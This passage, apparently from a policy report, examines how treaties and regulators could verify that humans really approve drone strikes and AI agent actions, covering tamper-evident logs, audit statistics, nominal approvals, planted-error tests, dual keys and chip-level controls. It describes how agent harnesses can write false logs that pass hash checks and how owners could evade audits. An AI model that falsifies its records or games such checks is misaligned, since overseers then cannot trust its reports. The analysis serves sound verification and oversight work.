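Someone who holds only the top hash can check that a given record is in the tree. They need the record and four other hashes, one neighbour from each level below the top. They recompute the path upwards and compare the result with the top hash. Doubling the number of records adds one level and therefore one hash, so proving that a record is among 2^20 (1,048,576) records takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes.

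A similar short proof shows that today's tree begins with yesterday's tree unchanged, so the log can only grow. Once the organisation has Monday's top hash, the owner cannot remove the record of one of Monday's attacks or, on Friday, insert an approval for it among Monday's records. Laurie and colleagues warned that a dishonest operator could still show different versions of a log to different readers. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* explains that the operator would have to keep up the false version permanently for any reader who had seen it. Two readers could expose the deception by comparing their logs, and treaty members could do the same by comparing top hashes.

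A hash tree could also fix a leak in the original scheme. Each identifier includes a time, so a thief who stole the organisation's database would learn how many attacks there had been and when. Gubrud and Altmann wrote that the thief would find only "strings of gibberish", which is true of the hashes but not of the times. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018) avoids this problem in its tree for nuclear sites by giving every point on a map grid its own place at the bottom of the tree, whether or not anything is there.

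A drone log could have an entry for every registered drone in every minute, and most entries would be sealed statements that the drone did not attack. A thousand drones would produce 1.44 million entries a day, and proving that one of them is in the log would take 21 hashes. To hide an attack, the owner would have to seal a false statement about a particular drone and minute, rather than just leave the attack out, and good outside evidence could later disprove that statement.

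Perry's system applies the same idea within a single record. Each entry in a "warhead passport" has eleven fields, such as time, location, operation and personnel, and each field is stored separately in a small hash tree. The other side can ask for the location alone and check it while the rest stays secret. A drone's owner could reveal how long the operator looked at the target but withhold the video. Each passport entry also comes with a zero-knowledge proof, a short piece of data showing that the hidden contents obey stated rules without revealing them. For a strike, such a proof could show that the order came before the launch.

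The US-Russian system exists as open-source code, and its developers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. It relies on each country keeping an accurate database of its own warheads. Perry thought this was a reasonable assumption because a state that lost track of its warheads would risk having them stolen, and foreign satellites might expose false entries. An army has less need for an accurate record of who approved each drone strike.

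### How many records to check

The organisation could choose records at random or ask for particular ones after a suspicious attack. Random checks are worth more than their number suggests. If a share f of the recorded attacks broke the rule, each random check misses with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

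| Share of recorded attacks that broke the rule | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | about 30,000 |

The total number of records hardly affects how well an audit works. Checking 300 records works as well for a set of a million as for a set of a hundred thousand, and slightly better for a very small set, where 300 is a good part of the whole. Rare breaches are hard to catch. A state whose drones acted alone in one attack out of a thousand would pass a 300-record audit about three times in four.

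The formula assumes that inspectors recognise a bad record when they see one. If they recognise only half of them, f is in effect halved, and the 95% chance of detection falls to 78%. The formula also assumes that the owner can produce every record inspectors request. If an owner may report 2% of its records as lost in the fighting without any consequence, it can include the 1% that would incriminate it. A treaty would need a limit on losses, or a rule that a missing record counts against the owner.

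Even a successful audit comes late, and Altmann expected a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year. An audit could deter a state that fears exposure, but it would not warn anyone of a surprise attack by drones that had just switched to autonomous mode.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A hash shows that nobody has changed a record since someone sealed it, but not that the record was true at that moment. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with an AI coding agent. The program that runs such an agent also logs what the agent does. The researchers gave one of these programs a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, and made it write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the AI model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check all 28 times.

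A drone's owner could cheat in the same way by falsifying the video before the console computes the hash. Software might generate video of the operator's hands, or the console might replay old footage of a person pressing the button. The owner would have little time, because the identifier has to reach the drone straight after the launch. The owner would also have to match the invented commands to the real target and to the data that the drone sealed separately. Forging the record of a single strike would be laborious, but a state that had prepared the software in advance could use it for every strike.

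An easier way to cheat is to have a real person at the console press the button whenever the machine proposes a target. The record would then be genuine and would support the claim that a person gave the command. It would also show what was on the screen and how long the operator took, so inspectors could at least pick out approvals made in under a second. But the timing alone would not show whether someone who took fifteen seconds really weighed the decision.

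Identifying the person who gave the order depends on the physical keys. Gubrud and Altmann would make operators accountable for controlling their keys at all times, which gives them a reason not to lend the keys out. However, a state that wanted to deceive inspectors could order operators to hand them over.

### Attacks that never reach the log

Sampling records cannot reveal an attack that was never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this, and the argument also applies to drones. A drone's log could be identical under two histories of the same week. In one, the drone attacked twice, each time on a person's order. In the other, it also attacked a third time on its own, and the owner left that attack out of the log. An inspector who reads only the log must give the same answer in both cases, so if the answer is that the rule was kept, it is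 wrong in the second. An inspector who wants to avoid ever confirming a false claim therefore cannot use the owner's log alone to confirm that the rule was kept, and better seals on the existing entries do not help.

Inspectors can prove a breach more easily than compliance. A single attack without an order proves a breach, if they have a complete list of orders to check it against. To confirm that the owner kept the rule, they need a source outside the owner's control that would have revealed any attack missing from the log.

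The glass box on the drone partly helps, because it can detect launches by itself and both sides can inspect its design. To fire in secret, the owner would have to disable the box or use an unregistered drone. But the owner keeps the box, like the security chip, for years, which gives it time to try to tamper with them.

Other evidence comes from the people under attack, who know where they were hit and have every reason to report it. Satellites, journalists and wreckage provide more. If outsiders can identify one in twenty of a state's drone strikes well enough to look it up in the log, and the state has left out 60 strikes, the chance that they catch at least one omission is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. With ten missing strikes, the chance falls to 40%. A state that left out only strikes in places with few witnesses, such as the open sea, would be less likely to be caught than these figures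 suggest.

Outsiders also have to show whose weapon it was and that it was of a kind the rule covers. A similar problem arises in Zhao's worked example, in which an invented firm's AI agent sends emails. The mail server recorded four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log lists three. Either the agent or a person using the same account may have sent the fourth, so Zhao leaves that case undecided. A crater is also ambiguous if both armies fly the same type of drone, or if an artillery shell could have made it.

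Inspectors can also check the log by counting munitions. If they find 500 missiles in a depot in January and 430 in June, with no deliveries in between, the log should account for the missing 70. If it lists only 66 launches, the owner has to explain the other four, perhaps as training shots or losses to an enemy raid. This method would suit expensive missiles in peacetime or in a small conflict. A state at war is unlikely to let foreigners count its stocks, and workshops make small attack drones too quickly for anyone to keep track of them.

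Gubrud and Altmann proposed combining the sealed records with national intelligence and routine inspections of the places where states develop, make and store the weapons. They thought intelligence should reveal any cheating large enough to pose a strategic threat. That seems plausible for a fleet of unregistered drones, which needs factories, crews and trials. It is less reassuring about a few unrecorded attacks by ordinary drones that the owner already has.

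A more direct way to prevent missing entries is to reject anything that is not in a log. Laurie and colleagues intended browsers to do this with certificates, which would force issuers to log them all. The crew of a truck cannot reject a missile, so the nearest equivalent would be a drone that cannot release one until its firing circuit receives proof that the order is in the log. The owner would also have to not tamper with the circuit.

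### Signed approvals for AI agents

Builders of AI agents (programs that send emails, spend money or change files on someone's behalf) are working on the same problem. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling what agents do, requires a signed receipt for every action. When a person's approval is involved, the receipt must include who the approver was, what they decided and when. But a receipt is only as trustworthy as the system that writes it. Dai and colleagues examined 16 software frameworks for running agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

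Records can also be incomplete without any intent to deceive. One widely used program in that study, SWE-agent, accepts only one action per reply from the AI model. When the model sent several, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, the logs of 19 out of 28 runs lacked some replies, and nothing in them showed that anything was missing.

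In Zhao's example, a firm claims that "a person approves every external email". Its agent sends a document to a press address after someone clicks to confirm in the chat window, and the agent logs the click. But the firm's policy requires an approval that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment, in a log that the agent does not write. That log has no such approval, so the claim is false. For a drone, the approval would have to name a particular truck at a particular place. A general "go" would not be enough, because it could later be applied to any target.

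Agents' actions are easier to record reliably than weapons' actions, because most of them reach a computer that belongs to someone else. In Figuera's design, the service that receives a request signs the receipt, so the agent's operator cannot forge one. Signing took the service about half a millisecond per request in tests. Figuera conceded that no service had adopted the system by mid-2026, and none has much reason to. An agent that acts without contacting a participating service leaves no receipt.

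Dai and colleagues tested an independent record more directly. They kept a ledger, outside the program that runs the agent, of everything that passed between the program and the AI model, and compared it with the program's own log. The comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 honest logs. Without the ledger, the best AI reader noticed about half of the alterations in a similar test. However, the researchers controlled the computer that ran the agents, and no treaty inspector will have that much control over a rival's drones.

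The glass boxes have had no comparable test. In 2024 Altmann still listed them as something for engineers to develop and try out in simulations, and wrote that cheating and countermeasures needed systematic study. Zhao, who had not tested the email method either, described a possible study in which testers would plant known breaches in a complete set of records, delete some entries, re-sign the rest, and count how often auditors reached the right verdict. Running the same trial on real weapons would require armed forces to take part.

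## When does a recorded approval show that the person really decided?

Sealing a record does nothing to prove that the person who gave the approval thought about it. Organisations have produced hundreds of thousands of nominal approvals without forging a signature. How outsiders discovered this matters because a rival state may not have the same means.

### Real signatures without real decisions

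People can sign records without checking them even when little of the work is automated, as happened in the American mortgage industry. In many states, a lender that wants to repossess a house has to file an affidavit in which an employee swears to know the facts of the loan. In 2010 a homeowner's lawyer questioned Jeffrey Stephan, who signed these affidavits for the lender GMAC Mortgage. Stephan testified that he signed thousands of documents a month without that knowledge, and estimated that the number reached 10,000. At that rate, he would have had about a minute for each if he had done nothing else for 176 working hours. Newspapers called the practice "robo-signing", and several large banks suspended foreclosures that autumn while they reviewed their paperwork. The signatures were Stephan's own, so examining them would not have revealed the problem. It came out in litigation, where a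 lawyer could make him answer under oath.

In 2023 ProPublica used internal records to describe a system that let doctors at the American health insurer Cigna refuse claims without opening the patient's file. The doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. A former Cigna doctor said that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings.

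An auditor who knows only how many decisions a person made and how many hours they worked can set an upper limit on the average time they spent on each. One medical director refused roughly 60,000 claims in a month, according to internal records quoted in Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*. Even if he had worked on nothing else, he would have had less than eleven seconds for each. Reporters could tell from this that something was wrong, even without the 1.2-second figure.

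The evidence about Lavender, an Israeli system for marking suspected militants in Gaza, is weaker. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the army had given officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. One of his sources said that staff often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, to check that it was male, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). The list reportedly held as many as 37,000 people at one point, and Israeli intelligence reportedly knew that the system was only 90% accurate. If one name in ten was wrong, a list of that size would include 3,700 people marked by mistake. Checking that the target was male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man.

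Abraham relied on testimony from unnamed intelligence officers, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts. The Israeli military, the IDF, denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorists. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other on the human check, since the military described its orders and Abraham's sources described what officers did. The twenty-second check may also have been only one step in the review. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, includes a claim that legal advisers and senior officers review targets later.

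RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* pointed out that outsiders cannot settle this without access to the military's own systems. A rival state that doubts that a human-decision rule is being followed would usually have to weigh anonymous testimony against an official denial, as Abraham's readers did.

### What judges have accepted

European courts have had to say what counts as a human decision because Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company that puts a person at the end of the process can argue that the article no longer applies.

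Uber closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud after its software flagged them. The company said that a specialist team had investigated each case and that two employees had to agree before closing an account. The court of first instance in Amsterdam accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated by the barrister Turner (2023).

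The two courts differed over how much Uber had to prove. The appeal judges noted that Uber had not shown what its team in Krakow did. Uber could not give examples or numbers of cases in which the team contacted a driver after a warning and the conversation decided whether the account stayed closed, according to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*. The judges ruled for three drivers but not for a fourth, whom Uber had interviewed before closing his account. They thought the interview made real human involvement plausible enough, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. An interview is good evidence because it leaves traces outside the company, such as the driver's memory, but it does not prove that the interviewer was willing to change the outcome.

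Under EU guidelines, the reviewer must also have the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the ruling. An auditor can check both from a job description and training records, but those documents don't show that the reviewer used either in a particular decision.

Sometimes there is no reviewer to assess. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber, partly over suspensions in which it found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions*, a notice from the French authority, CNIL. Uber replied that such suspensions were usually brief and it had never automated permanent closures, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

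The EU Court of Justice approached the matter from the other end in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score for how likely a person is to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. SCHUFA gave only a broad outline and said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions. In CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges reasoned in three steps:

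1. The word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. The calculation is automated, and it profiles the person.
3. The score affects the person significantly, because a bank that receives an insufficient one refuses the loan "in almost all cases".

The score was therefore an automated decision, even if a person at the bank signed the refusal. The judges warned that companies could otherwise get around the article by calling the score a preparatory step.

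The judges in Amsterdam had looked for signs of what the reviewer did. In the SCHUFA case, the judges only needed to know how closely the outcome followed the score, which an auditor can measure, and not whether a bank clerk had read the application carefully. But the Court of Justice relied on the referring German court's finding about this, and Verfassungsblog (2023) stressed that the result depends on that finding. The judgment gives no percentage at which a person's agreement with a machine becomes too frequent, so a bank that departs from the score in one case out of five can't be sure whether it agrees too often.

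Firms have a reason to make it look as though a person decided. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam judges limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Metikoš objected that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. Under the judges' reading, a company that employs a reviewer owes the driver less information than a company that doesn't, even if the reviewer does very little.

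### Time, agreement and opened files

If the delivery company that lets software draft its dismissal letters has kept an accurate log of every approval, an auditor can compute several things from it.

The simplest check is time per decision. If a driver's file runs to 800 words and people read about 240 words a minute, the manager needs over three minutes to read it. A median of four seconds shows that she usually did not. A median of four minutes is much weaker evidence that she did, because she may have left the file open without reading it. Once the company knows that auditors look at the median, it can program the screen to hold each file for four minutes. Auditors could respond by checking whether the time rises with the length of the file, as it would if she were reading. The company could then vary the delay with the length.

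The auditor can also compute how often the manager agrees with the machine. Agreement is harder to interpret than it looks, because a good machine and a lazy reviewer both push it up. Let e be the share of the software's proposals that are wrong, c the share of wrong proposals that the manager rejects, and w the share of correct proposals that she rejects. Her overall rejection rate is then:

r = e × c + (1 − e) × w

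Suppose a reviewer rejects 3% of the letters she checks. If 3% of the letters are wrong, she may be catching every error. If 30% are wrong, she catches at most one error in ten. The auditor can't distinguish these cases from the log alone and needs an independent estimate of the error rate, for example from having someone re-examine a random sample of files. The share of errors she catches can't exceed her rejection rate divided by the error rate, so if 10% of the letters are wrong, she catches at most 30% of the errors.

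A company can make its agreement rate look better by telling managers to reject a few letters at random. A manager who rejects 3% at random catches 3% of the errors but has the same agreement rate as the excellent reviewer. She could also reject only letters whose rejection does the company no harm, such as those it can send again next week. After the SCHUFA judgment, a bank has a similar reason to lend to a few applicants with poor scores.

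Records of which documents a reviewer opened are most useful for showing that the reviewer didn't open them. A doctor at the insurer Cigna who never opened a patient's file can't have judged what was in it, and an auditor can conclude this without deciding how much review is enough. A record that the file was opened proves little, since a reviewer can click through every page without reading, or have a script do it.

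### Sixty planted errors

A more direct method is for the auditor to slip cases with a known error into the reviewer's ordinary work and count how many she rejects. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into images of real bags.

Suppose a doctor approves refusals drafted by an insurer's software. An auditor plants 60 refusals that any careful doctor would reverse, and the doctor approves all 60. By the same arithmetic as for random checks of strike records, a doctor who catches 5% of such errors has a 4.6% chance of missing all 60. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that this doctor catches fewer than about 4.9% of them. An auditor who began by thinking every catch rate from zero to 100% equally likely would now be about 96% sure that the doctor's rate is below 5%.

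Smaller tests leave more room for doubt. If she misses all ten planted errors, we can conclude only that she probably catches fewer than 26% of errors. If she misses all twenty, the figure is 14%. The planted cases must also be hidden among many real ones. If one case in fifty is planted, a test with 60 planted cases requires 3,000 cases in total. The Cigna director with 60,000 refusals a month would review that many in little more than a day, but a commander who approves five strikes a week would need more than eleven years. Luckily, nominal approval is most likely where people approve the most cases, and those are the places where the test is practical.

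A test with planted errors shows how well a doctor catches real ones only if both are equally hard to spot. If the planted errors are easier to spot, a doctor who misses them all probably misses the real ones too. If they are harder, the test unfairly understates her ability to catch real errors.

An insurer that knows about the tests can warn its doctors when one is due. The doctors may also learn to recognise the planted cases themselves, perhaps because an invented patient has no earlier claims, and then reject those and approve everything else without review. The auditor can make both harder by building the planted cases from real mistakes that came to light later and inserting them without telling the managers. The company could also have a second program look for errors on the doctor's behalf, which would give her a good score even though she had not decided anything.

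To beat all of these measures together, someone has to open the files, wait, reject a believable share and recognise the tests. That is nearly as much work as doing the job for a human reviewer, but not for software that imitates one. If someone uses such software, the problem is again that the record was falsified before it was sealed.

Between rival states, planted errors are the hardest measure to use. An inspector would have to put a false truck on an operator's screen during a war and make sure the drone held its fire if the operator approved the attack. No army is likely to let a rival feed false targets into its consoles. An army might allow tests during an exercise, but operators behave differently when they know foreign inspectors are watching. It could also run the tests on its own staff and seal the results, but its rival would then have to trust it to choose fair tests.

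### How often people approve what AI agents request

AI agents now produce approval data on a very large scale. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at first asked users by default to approve each action. Users can turn these requests off, and many do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

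The same users also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interpreted this, plausibly, as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Experienced users therefore break a rule that requires a person to approve every action more than newcomers do, but some of them may be doing better than newcomers under a looser rule that requires only supervision.

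Anthropic examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and found that 73% "appear to have a human in the loop in some way". The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Anthropic's own model, Claude, made these classifications, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. The 73% would include actions that a person approved without reading them.

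Figures published in August suggest that many users approve requests without really deciding. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests probably concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate is expected. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval, which come up less often and contain more to disagree with. The 97% also excludes actions that users had exempted from approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, and actions taken in that mode leave no approval to examine.

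Anthropic also ran a planted-error test. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A person who caught 5% of errors would have about the same chance of missing 60 in a row as the doctor at the 5% limit.

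Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment measures how often the group was careful but not how consistent each tester is. One tester in seven may be reliably careful, or every tester may be careful one time in seven, and the difference would matter to an employer. Working in an artificial environment with no project of their own to lose may have made the testers careless, though knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful.

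The company published these figures to promote a replacement for the requests, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The check became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. It may be better at preventing damage, if the figures hold up outside Anthropic's own tests, but relying on it would break a promise that a person will approve each action, no matter how many commands it blocks. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

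A rule-maker who wants real decisions could instead have the machine ask less often, and about larger steps. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with these requests, but it does not show that they reject the right plans. Anthropic published no test of whether people catch errors planted in plans, and a rule-maker would want to ask for that result.

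## Can a second party share the decision instead of checking it?

A rival that cannot put false targets on an army's screens could instead ask for a key to the army's weapons. If a weapon cannot fire until the rival turns its key, the rival does not need complete records of that weapon's attacks, because the weapon cannot attack without the rival knowing. Governments have built arrangements like this, but only with allies and among their own troops.

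### Two keys for the Thor missiles

In February 1958 the United States agreed to station Thor nuclear missiles in Britain. Sixty, each with a 1.44-megaton warhead and a range of 1,500 miles, were on British bases until 1963. Britain owned and operated the missiles, while the United States kept ownership of the warheads, as its law required, and had its own personnel guard them, according to a minister's answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 15 March 1983 vol 39 c98W* (1983).

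The order to launch would have come down two separate chains of command, one British and one American, each ending with an officer who held a key. The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead (Twigge and Scott, 2000, *The Other Other Missiles of October*). Either government could therefore physically stop a launch, and each had a domestic audience to satisfy. In Britain, the Labour opposition was attacking the government over its lack of control of American nuclear operations. During the negotiations the government asked for a clause, covering some of the missiles, that would "at least appear to give the UK some physical control".

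The American key gave less assurance of control than the British one. The two governments first planned to store the warheads away from the missiles, but fitting them would have taken 24 to 57 hours, while missiles with warheads already in place could be launched in 15 minutes. In May 1960 they decided to fit the warheads permanently. According to a critical memo to the US Secretary of State, this left one firing key as the only real American control, and an ally with the other key could equally claim "exclusive custody". Only one American took part in each launch. Twigge and Scott thought it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, but perhaps not impossible that British crews could have armed the warheads themselves. One launch officer recalled that finding ways around the two keys was "a game we all played", apparently to find weaknesses so engineers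 could fix them.

The Soviet Union, the rival in this case, had no key. The arrangement gave it no say in a launch and no evidence about who would decide to launch.

Britain did not get a key to every American missile on its soil. When American cruise missiles were due to arrive in the 1980s, the minister told Parliament that an understanding to decide jointly was enough, because the United States would own and operate the missiles. *A matter of joint decision*, a history of that understanding, traces the consultation procedures to a June 1958 agreement between Macmillan and Eisenhower. Britain had a key to Thor because it partly owned the weapon. It could check the American promise about cruise missiles no better than a rival could.

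### Code locks and pairs of officers

Washington was also worried about weapons it had placed with other allies. In April 1962 a survey of allied bases, *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), found that at air force sites with bombs or missiles ready for use, American custodians did not control access to the fenced areas around them. The following June, President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those of American forces. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) has a memo attached by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, which lists four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty:

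1. Stop a mentally disturbed individual from using the weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in combat.
4. Make the weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that seized it.

These locks became known as permissive action links. The best version available in 1962 was an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon inoperable until it received a preset number. Wiesner thought it would probably be decisive against the first danger and would deter unauthorised use by troops. The lock could not fully deal with seizure, because captors would have time to work on it. To deal with seizure, the weapon would have to destroy itself when someone tampered with it.

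A permissive action link keeps a weapon locked until whoever holds the code releases it. Headquarters can rely on this only while the code stays at headquarters. Wiesner pointed out that in an emergency headquarters could give the code to the American custodian in the field, which would restore "the state of readiness and control that exists today". Minuteman missile crews in the United States also had to set a panel to an unlock code before they could launch. The Princeton researcher Blair (2015) claimed that until 1977 this code was eight zeros and every crew knew it. The US Air Force told Congress that such a code had never been used. If Blair is right, the lock worked but did not keep any crew from unlocking its missiles.

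The two-person rule addresses a narrower danger, a single person acting alone. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers have to agree that an order is valid. They check it against a code in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. They then turn two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both. Commanders can therefore be confident that no lone officer can launch, but a foreign state cannot see the keys turn. The rule also does not protect against a bad order from above, because both officers obey the same chain of command. At the NATO bases in the 1962 survey, the second person was sometimes a foreigner, and allied troops worked so closely with the weapons that they helped enforce the rule on the Americans.

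### Any two of three

Digital signatures let parties in different countries share a key without being in the same place. Suppose Washington, Beijing and an international organisation want an action to go ahead only if at least two of them agree. They could use a threshold signature, which splits a secret signing key into shares so that signing requires at least a set number of holders, in this case two.

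The method rests on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Let the secret key be s = 5, and choose a random slope, here 3. All the arithmetic is modulo 13, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 13:

f(x) = 5 + 3x (mod 13)

The three parties receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 1. The first two can recover the secret by extending their line back to x = 0:

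2 × 8 − 11 = 5

The other pairs can do the same with different multipliers. A party that holds only the 8 learns nothing about the secret, because each possible secret from 0 to 12 fits exactly one line through that party's point. Real systems replace 13 with a prime number of about 77 digits.

The parties should never actually recover the secret, however, because whoever saw it could sign alone from then on. Some signature schemes avoid this. In one called BLS, a computer converts the message into a mathematical object M and raises it to the power of the secret key, so the full signature here is M^5. Washington computes M^8 with its share and Beijing computes M^11 with its own. Anyone can then combine the two results:

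(M^8)^2 ÷ M^11 = M^(16 − 11) = M^5

The machine waiting for permission uses a matching public key to check the signature, and proceeds if it is valid. The parties can also create their shares jointly, so that nobody knows the whole secret even at the start.

If each party is unreachable 1% of the time, a key that needs both of two signatures fails about 2% of the time, and one that needs any two of three fails about 0.03% of the time. But with two of three, Washington and the organisation can authorise an action that Beijing opposes. A state that insists on a veto has to make its own signature compulsory, which also lets it block everything by not answering.

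### A key-holder need not be a person

A valid signature proves that enough shares took part, but not that a person made the decision. The signature M^5 is the same number whether two officials studied the request for a week or two scripts approved it automatically in a millisecond. It also does not show which two parties signed, so anyone who wants to know that later has to keep the partial signatures as well.

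Mechanical keys have the same weakness. According to Twigge and Scott, an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor missile in 1960 by leaning on its American keyway. The system registered American consent, although no American had decided to arm the missile.

Still, a second party can control how it decides whether to consent. If Beijing holds a share of the key, it can make sure that one of its officials reads each request, and it has a better reason to read carefully than an employee paid to approve his own company's letters. Beijing then knows that a person weighed the action, but that person is its own official, and the human-decision rule may have required one of Washington's commanders to decide. A shared key can replace such a rule with a stronger safeguard against unwanted actions, but it does not show that the owner followed the rule.

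### Chips that stop without permission

The most ambitious proposals for shared keys concern the chips that companies use to train AI models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor that would see everything going in and out of the chip. Tampering would erase the secret keys inside and might also destroy the chip. The processor could provide attestation, as a drone's security chip would, or it could also enforce rules set by the owner alone or by a group of states. It would block the chip unless it received a signed update about every three months.

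With a two-of-three signature, a licence for a very large training run could work as follows:

1. The developer submits a request that names the chips, the maximum amount of computation and an end date.
2. Officials of the three parties examine it, and any two of them sign.
3. The guarantee processors check the signature, start the run and count the computation.
4. When the run reaches the limit or the date, the chips stop unless the parties have signed an extension.

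A party can refuse by doing nothing, which is easier than catching and punishing a violator. But a state that withdrew its consent the day after a three-month update would have to wait almost three months for the chips to stop. More frequent updates would shorten the wait but make the owner more dependent on its rival's goodwill, perhaps for all the computing in the same building. Petrie and colleagues acknowledged that such a system could be abused and suggested requiring several major states to approve every rule. They also described a version that only verifies and never blocks, which would give no state new power to coerce another.

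The system governs only the chips that contain it, so a state that can make chips could start producing ordinary ones again. A processor also cannot determine what people will do with a result. It might detect that a model is searching for flaws in software, but not whether the user intends to repair or exploit them.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) proposed six separate layers of evidence about computing that occupies thousands of chips for months. One layer is security features inside the chips. Two more are devices outside them: taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use to check for undeclared activity. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and espionage. To cheat undetected, a state would have to defeat all six. The layers are meant to produce evidence. Baker and colleagues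 were cautious about mechanisms that can also enforce an agreement, and recommended that several parties approve any enforcement.

Very little of this exists. Some AI chips already have hardware that encrypts data and attests to software, but Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that it did not yet work across several chips, and large training runs use thousands. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours the idea, called the guarantee chips "not yet available" and the timeline uncertain. Baker and colleagues expected that all the hardware layers could be circumvented until engineers made substantial progress, and they considered the layers that rely on people closest to ready. Threshold signatures are easier to implement because they need only software.

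Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gave a reason for some optimism. He reviewed the checks on three kinds of nuclear treaty, which limit the spread of weapons, the size of the American and Russian arsenals, and testing. The strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure, though an undiscovered violation would not appear in that record. Weaker earlier systems did fail. The most notable one failed repeatedly because inspectors concentrated on the nuclear sites that states had declared and missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection. Shared keys would have the same weakness, because a licence could control every chip in the declared data centres while a hidden one kept running on chips without guarantee processors.

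### Decisions that can wait

Shared keys suit decisions that are rare and slow enough for a second party to consider. A three-month training run is a good candidate because a week of review would add about 8% to the time it takes to get the result. Launching a Thor missile took 15 minutes, which gave two officers time to receive and check their orders, and there were only 60 of the missiles.

Sharing the decision is harder for drone strikes, only partly because there are so many of them. If an army carried out a thousand strikes a day and each review took two minutes, five people working eight-hour shifts could handle them all. But a truck can drive away in two minutes. The request would also have to cross a radio link that someone may be jamming, and it would reveal to the key-holder where the next attack will fall. If the key-holder is the enemy, it will refuse the request and warn the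 truck.

Even close allies rarely accept a veto over their own weapons. UK Defence Journal's *Britain has full operational control over Trident* reports that the British government answered no when asked whether the United States could "prevent, veto or forbid" the use of British nuclear weapons. Thor was an exception because neither ally had a complete weapon without the other. Advanced chips might create a similar dependence, since few countries can make them. Petrie and colleagues expected export controls to create some of the demand for guarantee chips. But an exporter that insists on being able to switch off the chips it sells gains a veto over the buyer without giving one in return.

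A shared key might still be useful for armed drones if it protected the software rather than each strike. The drone would install only software that both sides had signed. Its owner could then order strikes without the rival's approval, but would need the rival's signature to add an autonomous mode. New software versions are infrequent enough for the rival to review each one, but it would have to understand the code, and the owner could replace the processor that checks signatures. Petrie and colleagues considered a related use of their chips in military drones, and called it a "very difficult problem" to ensure that nobody swaps out the chip when a conflict starts.

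## What have the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed about verification?

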